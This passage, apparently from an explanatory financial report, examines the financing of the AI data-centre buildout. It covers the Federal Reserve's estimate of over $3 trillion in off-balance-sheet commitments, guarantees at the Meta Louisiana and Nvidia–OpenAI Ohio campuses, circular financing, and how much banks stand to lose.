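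The reassuring argument does not cover every borrower either. Quartz treats Oracle as an exception, and the smaller developers behind much of the Fed's $680 billion have no advertising or software business to fall back on. Their lenders rely on tenants paying the rent, as the telecoms lenders relied on traffic.

Unlike fibre, which can lie unused in the ground for years and still carry traffic, AI chips lose much of their value as better ones appear. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of a campus, or some $28 billion of the $41 billion for one gigawatt. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) found that most of the bonds the hyperscalers issued in 2025 had maturities of more than five years. A company could still be repaying a bond after the chips bought with it are obsolete.

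Because chips are retired sooner than fibre-optic cable, an idle data centre is worse security for lenders than an idle cable. But a surplus of chips could harm the industry as a whole less than the surplus of fibre did, because it would shrink within a few years as companies retired old equipment. The surplus of fibre kept prices low for much longer.

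## The $3 trillion of commitments that are not counted as debt

In the section "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout", the Board also added up the off-balance-sheet obligations of the seven large technology companies whose recorded debt it tracked. These are commitments to pay, certain or conditional, that a company does not record as debt. By the middle of 2026 they came to more than $3 trillion, Lichtenberg reported. Signed leases that had not yet begun made up over $1 trillion, and take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees made up over $2 trillion.

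Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer must pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. A cloud company that agreed to buy 15 years of a power plant's output, for example, would owe the money even if its data centre stood idle. A residual value guarantee is a promise to make up the difference if an asset, such as a building or a batch of chips, is worth less than an agreed sum at a later date.

Barr said in Milan that these obligations have grown faster than the companies' recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). For example, the credit rating agency Moody's reports in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that unstarted leases at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from $231 billion at the end of 2024 to $662 billion a year later. Microsoft's alone rose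 from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to 9fin's *Off balance sheet on the mind*.

### Why the accounts leave them out

When a company signs a lease on a data centre that the landlord is still building, US accounting rules do not require it to record the rent as a liability on its balance sheet, because it has not yet received anything. When the lease begins, the company records a liability for the future rent and an asset for the right to use the building.

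The leases in the $3 trillion are therefore missing from the companies' balance sheets largely because they have not begun yet. David Gonzales, one of the Moody's analysts, told Fortune (2026) that the companies had not avoided a liability and that the leases were "yet to be on the balance sheet". Microsoft's leases will begin between its 2027 and 2033 financial years.

Most purchase contracts, by contrast, will never become debt. In *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, a post for the financial software company Finterm, Leung (2026) explains that each side still owes the other something. The supplier owes chips, electricity or construction work, and the buyer owes payment as these arrive. On delivery, the buyer records new equipment or an expense, and records a liability only for any bill it hasn't yet paid.

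Companies normally record a guarantee at its estimated fair value from the start. Moody's points out that a residual value guarantee in a lease is an exception. The tenant records nothing until a payout is probable, and it owes a payout only if the lease ends and the property is then worth less than the guaranteed sum. Meta has recorded no liability for its guarantee of up to about $28 billion at a campus in Louisiana.

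The rule on lease renewals can lower the reported figures further. A tenant counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a chance above 70 percent. A company that will probably renew, but is not reasonably certain to, can leave out the later rent. It can also leave out the guarantee, because the lease will probably not end.

Meta's initial four-year leases in Louisiana commit it to about $12.3 billion, with options to stay for up to 20 years. At the same rent, 20 years would cost more than $60 billion. Totals based on company disclosures leave out such optional rent, so the companies may end up spending more than the Fed's figure.

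The companies disclosed the commitments in the notes to their accounts. Nikkei, a Japanese business newspaper, had described $1.65 trillion of similar commitments at five of the companies as "hidden debt". In response, Leung reproduced the sum from their filings by adding $821 billion of unstarted leases to $829 billion of purchase and construction contracts. He objected to "hidden" because the commitments were public, and to "debt" because the five companies' actual borrowings were about $430 billion.

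### How much the seven firms already owe

For comparison, the same companies' recorded debt had passed $800 billion by mid-2026 according to EconoTimes, but not according to Barr. Barr's version is more reliable because Lichtenberg quoted the governor directly, while EconoTimes paraphrased the Board's report. The difference between the two accounts may also be small. 9fin counted $3.5 trillion of total obligations at a slightly different group, which includes the rocket and AI company SpaceX, and classed $2.7 trillion of them as off-balance-sheet, leaving about $800 billion on the balance sheets. The seven companies' recorded debt was therefore probably close to $800 billion in mid-2026 and likely to be above it by December.

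The definition of debt matters more than the date. Leung's $430 billion covers only bonds, loans and similar borrowing at five companies. Moody's also counts leases that have begun. On that basis the same five owed roughly $590 billion at the end of 2025, since Moody's put their $662 billion of unstarted leases at 113 percent of adjusted debt. Broadcom and Nvidia would have to owe a great deal to raise Leung's figure to $800 billion, so the Board's measure probably includes some recorded leases.

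On any of these dates, the unrecorded commitments are nearly four times the recorded debt. EconoTimes reported that the Bank of England reached a similar total for the hyperscalers, just over $4 trillion of debt and commitments combined. Both central banks presumably relied on the same company disclosures, so their agreement is more a check on the arithmetic than independent evidence.

### Undiscounted maximums

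Barr called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value". The Board cautioned that the figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. Many headlines left out these qualifications.

"Nominal" means that the Board added up payments at face value, whether they are due next year or in 2045. A payment far in the future is a smaller burden than the same payment today, because a company could set aside less money now and let it earn interest until the payment is due. Discounting converts each future payment into the amount the company would need to set aside today.

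Suppose a company signs a 20-year lease at $100 million a year, payable at the end of each year. The nominal total is $2 billion. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the first payment is worth $95 million today and the last only $38 million. For annual rent *R*, interest rate *r* and *n* years, the value of all the payments is:

*R* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*

With these numbers, the result is about $1.25 billion, or 62 percent of the nominal total. If the lease does not begin for another three years, its value today falls to about $1.08 billion. At an interest rate of 8 percent, a lease starting now would be worth $0.98 billion, less than half of the nominal total.

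Real leases show the same effect. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft listed $89.7 billion of future payments on finance leases, which the accounting rules treat much like purchases with borrowed money. It recorded them as a liability of $66.6 billion, or 74 percent of face value. The reduction is smaller than in the example because the leases had an average of 13 years left and Microsoft discounted the payments at 4.5 percent.

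If the same ratio held for the $1 trillion of unstarted leases, they would add about $740 billion of liabilities as they began. Even after discounting, that is nearly as much as the seven companies' recorded debt in mid-2026. The companies would not owe it all at once, since they would be paying off early leases before later ones started.

The word "maximum" applies most clearly to guarantees, for which the Board's method counts the most a company could have to pay, even if a payout is unlikely. Some other commitments are also conditional. Microsoft disclosed that part of its $329.1 billion depends on contractual conditions being met, and Leung found that companies could cancel some purchase contracts for a fee.

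Even after these adjustments, a commitment differs from a debt because the company has yet to receive what it will pay for. A borrower has usually spent the lender's money already, while a company that has ordered chips can use them, once they arrive, to earn the money to pay for them. The difference narrows in a downturn, because unwanted chips and empty data centres earn little and the company must still pay for them.

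How risky these commitments are also depends on the size of the companies. Microsoft's operations brought in $182.9 billion of cash in the year to June 2026. Spread evenly over 15 years, its $329.1 billion of leases that have not yet started would cost about $22 billion a year, or 12 percent of that cash. Customers had also agreed to buy $684 billion of Microsoft's services, and most of that future revenue is not on its balance sheet either. Leung rightly warns that such a backlog does not cancel the risk, since some of those customers could struggle to pay if AI spending fell.

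### The total rebuilt from company filings

The Board published the totals without a breakdown by company. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, compiled one from the disclosures in each company's filing closest to 30 June. These add up to $3.18 trillion: $1.14 trillion of leases that have not yet started, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion of guarantees for other companies.

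| Type of commitment | The Board's published figure | The Board's chart, as read by Cape Fear Advisors | Rebuilt from filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | Over $1 trillion | About $1.0 trillion | $1.14 trillion |
| Contracts and guarantees | Over $2 trillion | About $2.07 trillion | $2.04 trillion |
| Total | Over $3 trillion | About $3.07 trillion | $3.18 trillion |

The totals differ by less than 4 percent. The gap is larger for leases, perhaps partly because the companies' financial quarters end on different dates. The Board did not specify exactly which contracts it counted, so the individual categories may differ even though the totals are close.

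Guarantees for other companies make up about 4 percent of the rebuilt total. Alphabet has given $51.4 billion, Broadcom $29 billion, Meta $28 billion, Nvidia $3.5 billion and Oracle $3.3 billion. Most of Alphabet's amount backs the debts of data-centre ventures, and excluding that backing would lower the share to about 2.3 percent. In August, after the date of the Board's chart, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio. Including that guarantee would nearly double the amount guaranteed, to $220 billion, and raise its share to about 7 percent.

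Some of the main inputs match company disclosures. Microsoft disclosed the largest lease figure, $329.1 billion, and Meta's $28 billion appears in the passage from its annual report that Moody's reproduced. Hudson Labs' *Oracle Has $260B of Data Center Leases Off Its Balance Sheet* gives a figure for Oracle, another large tenant. Using that figure, Microsoft and Oracle together would account for about half of the rebuilt lease total.

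Alphabet's $707 billion of supply, energy and content contracts is the most important input, making up more than a third of all the purchase contracts. The evidence for this figure is indirect. When Leung added Alphabet's next filing to his count for five companies, the total rose from $1.65 trillion to $2.14 trillion. That increase of nearly half a trillion dollars from one company's quarterly update makes the $707 billion figure believable but doesn't confirm it.

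Cape Fear Advisors published the reconstruction in its newsletter, so it has less authority than an audit or a Fed estimate. The firm disclosed that it holds no direct positions in the companies, though it may own some of their shares through funds. It also uses the AI model Claude in its work, and Amazon and Alphabet are investors in Claude's developer, Anthropic. The firm's figures are still useful because anyone can check them against the filings.

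The breakdown also shows that "AI commitments" is a loose description, since Alphabet's contracts include content, which has little to do with data centres. The total may count the same project more than once. If a cloud company orders chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders the parts to make them, both orders are commitments by companies in the group. Nvidia's supply and capacity contracts alone come to $279 billion.

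### Orders that other companies borrow against

About 96 percent of the rebuilt total is the seven companies' own leases and orders, so the $3 trillion is largely their planned spending. Much of the equipment under contract will appear as capital spending when it arrives, so adding the $3 trillion to forecasts of future spending would count the same equipment twice. The companies also chose these purchases, and most can probably afford them.

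The promises matter for financial stability because other businesses can borrow against them. A developer with no building and little money of its own can show lenders a long lease signed by Microsoft and borrow against the expected rent. BIS describes a common arrangement in which a separate company owns the data centre and raises the debt. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake in that company and commits to long-term leases or purchases of computing capacity. According to 9fin, a much smaller development company usually issues the debt when the funding comes from public markets.

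The commitment therefore stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, while a debt appears on someone else's. The Board's estimate of $1.1 trillion in outstanding advanced computing debt already includes some of that debt, so the $3 trillion and the $1.1 trillion should not be added together either. The rent that Microsoft has promised, for example, will repay a loan for the same project.

If AI demand disappoints but the tenant keeps paying, the developer can repay its lenders, and the tenant's shareholders bear the loss. Lenders are more exposed if the developer cannot finish the building or fails to meet conditions on which the lease depends, or if the lease ends before the loan does. This last risk is becoming more important. US data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but Moody's found that AI is leading tenants to sign shorter ones, closer to the equipment's useful life of four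 to six years.

Residual value guarantees help fill that gap, so their importance is out of proportion to their share of the total. Without such a promise, few lenders would finance a specialised building whose only tenant could leave after four years. The Board concluded that the largest technology companies might absorb losses from weaker firms in a downturn, and that their exposure could be substantially larger than their recorded liabilities.

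## How guarantees tie strong companies to weak ones: campuses in Louisiana and Ohio

Two large deals show who bears the loss when a tenant leaves or fails. In Louisiana, Meta has guaranteed the value of buildings it will rent. In Ohio, Nvidia has guaranteed part of what OpenAI owes its landlord.

### Meta's campus in Louisiana

Meta will use the whole Hyperion campus but owns only a fifth of the joint venture that holds it. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the other 80 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). The partners expected the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment to cost about $27 billion, not including chips.

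Most of the money came from lenders. Meta said Blue Owl would raise part of its capital by selling debt to PIMCO and other bond investors. Feeley's opinion piece *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* (2026) puts the bonds at $27.3 billion. Bloomberg valued the whole private capital deal at $30 billion, so about nine-tenths of it was debt. Deals like this rely on special purpose entities, separate companies that each own one project and borrow against it. Meta leaves the joint venture out of its consolidated accounts, so the bonds do not appear among Meta's debts.

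Meta's initial leases commit it to paying about $12.3 billion over four years. That would cover less than half of the bonds, even before interest.

Meta therefore added the residual value guarantee, which lasts for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and certain conditions are met, its payment to the joint venture depends on the agreed sum *G*, the campus's actual value *V* (if lower) and a cap *C*. The payment is roughly:

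the smaller of *G* − *V* and *C*

The cap is about $28 billion, slightly more than the bond issue. If the agreed sum were $25 billion and the campus were worth $15 billion when Meta left, Meta would pay $10 billion. The guarantee helped start a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

The guarantee also gives Meta a reason to stay. In the example, leaving would cost as much as three years' rent, and Meta would no longer have the use of the data centre. A four-year lease on these terms is therefore closer to a long lease than it looks, though Meta could still leave without a penalty if the campus had kept its value.

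Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because payments under it "are not probable", in the company's words as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. That judgement is reasonable, since Meta would have to pay only if it left and the campus lost value. However, the two events are linked, because Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for AI had collapsed, which is also when the campus would be worth least. The accounting test also depends on how likely a payment is, not how large it would be. A company with a one-in-five chance of paying $28 billion would record no liability, even though its expected cost is $5.6 billion.

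Feeley argues that the bondholders are really lending to Meta, which is close to true for the first 16 years. After that, Meta could leave without covering a fall in the campus's value, and repayment of any remaining debt would depend on what the campus could still earn.

Meta has since repeated the arrangement in El Paso, Texas, where the asset manager BlackRock will own 80 percent and the financing includes $12.5 billion of debt. Feeley reports that by 30 September Meta put its maximum possible loss on such ventures at $68.4 billion, including $41.5 billion of residual value guarantees. Much of the rest is presumably rent, because Meta could owe both rent and a guarantee payment on the same buildings.

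### OpenAI's campus in Ohio

The landlord in Ohio is SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese group SoftBank. It is building the PORTS-Pike campus on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. Nvidia (2026) announced on 17 August that SB Energy will own and run the data centre and that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, will rent it for 20 years. Nvidia guaranteed part of OpenAI's obligations in return for a promise that the campus would use Nvidia's AI systems almost exclusively.

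Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion some months earlier, as Rooprai and Bautzer reported in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026). SB Energy's investors therefore include both its future tenant, OpenAI, and OpenAI's chip supplier, Nvidia.

Nvidia had considered a guarantee of about $250 billion, compared with the final cap of $105 billion. Its shares fell 4.5 percent in morning trading when the larger plan became known in July, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026).

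| | Louisiana | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Meta | OpenAI |
| Owner | Blue Owl funds (80 percent) and Meta (20 percent) | SB Energy |
| Guarantor | Meta | Nvidia |
| Maximum payment | About $28 billion | $105 billion |
| Lease | Four years, with options to stay for up to 20 | 20 years |
| Main trigger | Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than the agreed sum | OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments |

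The full $105 billion is not at stake yet. In its quarterly report for the period to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) said that SB Energy will build the campus in nine phases, and that each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for that phase begins. Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028. The sum guaranteed for each phase shrinks over the 20-year lease. The guarantees end early if certain events occur, such as OpenAI getting a satisfactory credit rating.

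If OpenAI ran out of money in 2027, SB Energy and its construction lenders therefore probably could not claim on Nvidia. They also bear the risk that the campus opens late. The campus needs at least 10 gigawatts of new power generation, and Cape Fear Advisors quoted SB Energy as saying it had no agreement with any government body on funding the power plants.

News reports disagreed about what Nvidia had guaranteed. State of AI (2026) ran the headline *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent*, but Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, described a guarantee of the data centres' value. Nvidia's own wording partly supports both accounts. It called the contracts "residual value guaranties" in a regulatory filing quoted by Universal Asset Owners (2026), but said in its quarterly report that they cover defined portions of lease and power payments.

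Augment's *Nvidia Guaranteed Up to $105B on OpenAI's Ohio Lease* could reconcile these descriptions. It says Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults and SB Energy then cannot re-let or sell the campus at a similar valuation. A missed payment would allow a claim on the guarantee, and Nvidia's payment would depend on how much of the loss SB Energy could recover elsewhere.

Nvidia's total guarantees rose by $9.5 billion to $118 billion in the following quarter, but the Ohio part remained at $105 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Guarantees for other partners must have grown, then, from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. Nvidia had made no payments under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). These figures come from a commentary Nvidia published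 on 17 November. The full quarterly report, which would restate the terms, was due by 4 December, and Nvidia had not filed it when Cape Fear Advisors checked on 30 November.

### From a missed payment to the guarantor's loss

A simplified case with invented figures shows how a loss could reach a guarantor. Suppose a special purpose entity spends $10 billion on a data centre, with $2 billion from its owners and $8 billion from bondholders. A young AI company rents the building. A chipmaker guarantees that the building will be worth at least $8 billion if the tenant defaults, but caps its payment at $4 billion.

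The AI company then fails to raise new funding and misses its rent. The lease gives it some time to catch up, but it has no money. The special purpose entity has no other income, so it soon uses up its reserves and misses a payment to its bondholders.

The entity looks for a new tenant or a buyer. Other AI companies are also short of money, and the best offer for the building is $5.5 billion. The entity calls the guarantee. The chipmaker never owned the building or recorded the debt as its own, but it has to pay the $2.5 billion difference between the sale price and the guaranteed value. The bondholders recover their full $8 billion.

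If the building sold for only $3 billion, the cap would leave the bondholders with part of the loss:

| Sale price | Owners lose | Chipmaker loses | Bondholders lose | Bondholders' loss with no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.5 billion | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $3 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |

The guarantee moves some of the loss from the bondholders to the chipmaker's shareholders but does not reduce the total, which is $4.5 billion in the milder case and $7 billion in the worse one.

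A guarantor can try to get its money back from the tenant. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any payment it makes under the Ohio guarantee, but Feeley notes that Nvidia would need this promise only if OpenAI had already defaulted. The promise may still be worth something, because bankrupt companies often repay part of what they owe, and a company that is only short of cash may recover.

A payment of $105 billion would be more than three times the debt Nvidia had recorded at the end of July, which was $33.4 billion. Nvidia could probably afford it, since it earned nearly $60 billion in that quarter alone and the phases would spread the cost. But much of its profit comes from selling chips to AI companies, and a crisis that ruined OpenAI would probably reduce those sales too.

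Lenders can also lose money before anyone defaults. Feeley describes a planned campus in New Mexico whose future tenant, Oracle, gave notice of *force majeure*, a claim that events outside its control excused it from some obligations. If the parties agree that delays in the power supply qualify, Oracle could defer rent for up to three years. Oracle called such notices commonplace, but the price of the project's debt fell from about 90 cents on the dollar in September to about 80.

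### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier or large customer also funds the firm it trades with or guarantees its debts. For example, a supplier may buy shares in its customer or promise to buy services back from it.

Suppose a chipmaker sells $100 million of chips a year to customers who pay from their own income. It then invests $40 million in a start-up, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales rise to $140 million, an apparent increase of 40 percent, although no new money has come from outside the two companies. If the extra chips cost $10 million to make, the chipmaker also reports $30 million more in gross profit. It still holds a stake in the start-up worth $40 million on paper.

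If the start-up attracts enough paying users, the demand was real and the investment helped it arrive sooner. If the start-up fails, the chipmaker writes off its $40 million stake, which cancels the $30 million profit and leaves a $10 million loss, equal to the cost of making the chips. Sales fall back to $100 million, and anyone who expanded a factory or lent money because of the 40 percent growth has made a mistake.

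A guarantee can have a similar effect without the chipmaker paying any cash at first. If a bank lends the start-up $40 million because the chipmaker has guaranteed the loan, the chipmaker's sales still rise to $140 million. The money comes from the bank, but the chipmaker would bear the loss if the start-up failed.

Nvidia does all of these things on a large scale. Fortune (2026) reported that it has publicised investments of nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. It has also committed to buying $36 billion of cloud services from AI clouds, smaller cloud companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing power. This obligation shrinks as other customers use the capacity. An AI cloud can therefore order chips knowing that Nvidia will rent them if no one else does.

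Nvidia's accounts show that it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July and had revenue of $177.8 billion. If all of that money had come back to Nvidia as sales in the same period, it would account for 24 percent of revenue. This is a rough upper limit, and the true share is likely to be lower, since AI developers also have to pay for staff and electricity.

About half of Nvidia's revenue in the latest of those quarters came from hyperscalers, which have large incomes of their own. This is good evidence that circular financing does not explain most of the demand for its chips. But some of the hyperscalers' demand may itself be circular, because companies such as Amazon and Alphabet have invested in the AI developer Anthropic and also supply its computing power. Nvidia's accounts do not show how much of a hyperscaler's order depends on customers like Anthropic.

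Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, denied that the Ohio deal was circular, saying that OpenAI would pay the lease. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said Nvidia's investments in its partners carried low risk and high potential reward, and that a shortage of computing power, not of customers, was limiting the AI developers' growth. Both arguments depend on AI developers earning enough from their users to cover the rent and the chips, so that the money comes from outside the companies making these deals.

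Nvidia also has a strong commercial reason to take the risk. It estimates that each generation of chips at the Ohio campus could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, according to a report on Webull. At Nvidia's recent gross margin of 75 percent, the gross profit would be $112 billion to $150 billion, more than the $105 billion cap. If buyers paid for one full generation before OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia could still make a profit overall, but the lenders who financed those purchases might lose money.

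### Loans secured on chips

The guarantees that Nvidia disclosed in August support land, power and buildings. The Board also found that makers of GPUs (graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip) often guarantee the residual value of chips used as collateral, which a lender can seize if the borrower defaults. According to 樊, the Board saw these guarantees, together with the equity stakes that often accompany them, as creating circular financing.

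Chips are difficult collateral because nobody knows how fast they will lose value. Feeley reports that the short-term rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip fell by about 57 percent between late 2023 and October 2025. The same article also gives a larger fall, from $8 an hour to $1.70, but that figure compares two kinds of rental contract. But the price on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour to $2.35 between October 2025 and March 2026.

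Suppose a company buys $100 million of chips with an $80 million loan and repays $20 million a year. After two years it owes $40 million. If the chips have lost 57 percent of their value, they are worth $43 million, which still covers the loan. If they have lost 70 percent, they are worth $30 million, and a chipmaker that had guaranteed a value of $40 million would have to cover the $10 million shortfall.

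The resale value could easily fall faster than the rental price, because a two-year-old chip also has fewer years of rent left to earn. Companies disagree about how long chips last. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud, spreads the cost of its servers over six years in its accounts. Its rival Nebius used four years until January 2026 and now uses five.

A guarantee from the chipmaker solves this problem for the lender but gives the chipmaker an odd incentive, because a successful new chip could increase what it owes on the old ones. The new chip's profits may outweigh that cost, but the chipmaker still has partial control over the risk it has guaranteed.

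Lenders seem to care more about who will pay for the computing power than about the chips. In March CoreWeave took out a loan that Moody's rated investment grade, at 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. It has since paid 4.5 and 5.5 points above benchmark on loans secured on broadly the same chips. Feeley attributes the gap to the customers behind the loans, and those behind the most expensive one had low credit ratings or none. Market conditions may also have changed between the loans, but the gap fits the Board's view that support from a stronger company can let a weaker one borrow.

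### Safer lenders and more exposed guarantors

The Board's view that the largest technology companies may absorb losses is reassuring for lenders. Meta and Nvidia could survive losses that would bankrupt a developer, and their shareholders cannot withdraw money from the companies as depositors can from a bank. If these companies absorbed the losses from a failed project, it would be less likely to set off a chain of defaults.

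The Board also warned that guarantors may be more exposed than their accounts suggest. Nvidia is profitable enough to manage a single guarantee, but many of its risks depend on the same customers. If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia could have to make payments in Ohio, sell fewer chips and lose value on its shareholdings. Gains on those shareholdings made up about a sixth of its pre-tax profit in the six months to July.

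Guarantees may also encourage more borrowing. Lenders competed to finance Hyperion because Meta had backed it, and companies have since used similar arrangements elsewhere. According to a Financial Times count that Feeley cites, technology companies had moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending off their books through special purpose vehicles by December 2025. That total includes one deal still in progress. Van Nieuwerburgh concludes that such structures "transform rather than eliminate risk". The projects can carry heavy debts while the companies that rent them appear to owe little.

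Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio covers only some of OpenAI's obligations and could end if OpenAI obtained a good credit rating. If OpenAI's finances later worsened, the lenders might no longer have Nvidia's guarantee. Many projects may have no comparable guarantee.

Investors who cannot tell which debts have strong backing may sell the safe ones along with the risky ones. Barr, quoted by Lichtenberg, warned that this lack of transparency "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". The Board found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt.

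## What a fall in AI shares would do to banks, funds and the economy

In the Board's scenario, AI companies would earn less than investors expected and their shares would fall. These companies make up so much of the stock market that the main indexes would fall too. Lenders would begin to doubt that data centres could earn enough to repay their debts, so they would charge more or stop lending. Companies that depend on borrowing would build less, and the lost spending would slow the economy.

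A fall in shares does not always do this much damage. US shares lost about half their value between March 2000 and October 2002, yet the 2001 recession lasted only eight months and the large banks survived. The fall in house prices that led to the 2008 crisis did far more harm because banks and other heavily indebted institutions held much of the mortgage debt.

### How expensive shares were

The Board's main measure of share prices is the forward price-to-earnings ratio, which the Federal Reserve's *Asset Valuations* defines as the price of shares divided by expected earnings over the next 12 months. If a share costs $100 and the company is expected to earn $4 per share, the ratio is 25. The S&P 500's ratio was above its historical median in November.

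Another measure is the equity premium, the extra return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe government bonds. Nobody can observe it directly, so the Fed estimates it from the earnings yield (the price-to-earnings ratio turned upside down) and the real yield on a ten-year US government bond:

equity premium ≈ (expected earnings ÷ share price) − real bond yield

In the example, the earnings yield is 4 percent, so if the bond pays 2 percent above inflation, the premium is 2 percentage points. The actual premium was near the low end of its historical range, according to 樊, so investors were accepting little extra return for the risk of owning shares. When bond yields rise, as they had since the spring, the premium shrinks further unless share prices fall or expected earnings increase.

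The Fed calls this estimate crude. It uses only one year of expected earnings, so it makes a fast-growing company look more expensive than it may be. If AI profits grow for many years, today's prices could prove reasonable. Shares can also stay expensive for a long time, so both measures are poor guides to when prices will fall.

They are more useful for judging how large a fall could be. Suppose a share trades at $100, which is 25 times its expected earnings of $4. If analysts cut their forecast to $3.20, and investors, now less hopeful about growth, will pay only 20 times earnings, the price drops to $64. That is a 36 percent fall in the price after a 20 percent cut in expected earnings.

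A few companies would account for much of the loss. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that seven companies produced about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since the launch of ChatGPT. Their combined value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

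The European Central Bank's (ECB) *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warned that AI share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations, and that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) lists competition from cheaper AI models and worries about financing among the ECB's possible triggers for a fall.

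The damage to the wider economy would depend partly on why AI shares fell. If cheaper models cut the leading developers' profits, businesses that buy AI services would gain from lower prices. If customers found AI less useful than they had hoped, there would be no such gain to offset the losses.

### The banks' exposure of nearly $1 trillion

Lichtenberg quotes the Board as saying that the largest US bank holding companies have "close to $1 trillion of exposure". The borrowers include large technology firms, data-centre developers, special purpose entities, private credit vehicles and utilities.

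Exposure is roughly what the banks would lose if every one of these borrowers failed and repaid nothing. The loss a bank should expect is much smaller:

expected loss = exposure × probability of default × share of the money lost after a default

On $1 trillion of loans, banks would lose $8 billion if borrowers with 2 percent of the debt defaulted and the banks recovered 60 cents on the dollar. In a severe slump, with defaults at 15 percent and recoveries at 50 cents, they would lose $75 billion. These rates are invented, and the true ones would differ greatly between borrowers. Microsoft can repay a loan from its software business and a utility can collect from millions of households, but a developer may have only one tenant.

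Neither Lichtenberg nor EconoTimes breaks down the $1 trillion by type of borrower, so losses can't be realistically estimated from their figures. The total may also include unused credit lines, because the Fed counts these in its figures for bank lending to other financial firms. Companies tend to draw on their credit lines when other lenders pull back, so banks could end up lending more to AI companies just as those companies become riskier.

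Bank capital, the money that shareholders have put in or left in the business, absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo had more than $700 billion of common equity capital at the end of 2025. The hypothetical $75 billion loss would use up about a tenth of that, even if these four banks bore all of it. This comparison suggests that AI lending alone would be unlikely to bring down the largest banks, though a bank that had concentrated its loans on weak developers could still get into trouble.

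Banks also have unrealized losses on their securities. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* (May 2026) put the market value of these securities at $300 billion below book value at the end of 2025. Bond yields have risen since then, which has probably widened the gap. A bank can avoid the loss on a bond by holding it until the issuer repays it, but not if the bank has to sell early to raise cash.

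Whether these losses would add to those from AI depends on what caused the slump. If weak AI profits caused it, investors would probably move into government bonds, which would raise the value of the banks' bonds. If a jump in bond yields caused the fall in shares, the banks could lose on their bonds and AI loans at the same time.

### What the stress test covers

The Fed evaluates the large banks' exposures in its annual stress test, EconoTimes reported. Fed staff design a hypothetical severe recession and project each bank's income, losses and capital through it. In the 2025 scenario, share prices fell by about half and unemployment reached 10 percent. In the projections, the 22 banks together lost more than $550 billion, and their common equity fell from 13.4 percent of risk-weighted assets to a low of 11.6 percent, compared with a regulatory minimum of 4.5 percent. (Risk weighting counts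 safer assets at less than their full value.)

That is good evidence that large banks could survive a stock market crash with a deep recession. The losses in the test were about seven times the hypothetical $75 billion loss on AI loans. However, the Fed's models rely heavily on how borrowers behaved in the past, and much data-centre debt is too new to have been through a downturn. A general recession scenario could also miss how AI borrowers are linked, since many of them depend on the same few tenants and chipmakers.

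The main test does not measure the health of hedge funds, bond funds, business development companies or insurers, although their failure could cause losses for banks. In 2025 the Fed partly addressed this with a separate exploratory exercise that did not affect banks' capital requirements. The exercise included the failure of five large hedge funds and found that large banks could cope.

A bank can also pass the test and lend less afterwards. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and $10 billion of capital, and aims to keep its capital at a tenth of its loans. If it writes off $1 billion of loans, it has $99 billion of loans and $9 billion of capital. To get back to its target without raising new capital, it must cut its lending by another $9 billion, and the businesses that lose their loans may have nothing to do with AI.

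This is one way a fall in AI shares could tighten credit for everyone. In May, when discussing higher interest rates, the Federal Reserve said that falling asset values at financial institutions can similarly reduce the supply of credit. Banks with capital well above their targets would have less need to cut lending, so their near-record capital ratios matter to borrowers as well as depositors.

### How borrowing forces investors to sell

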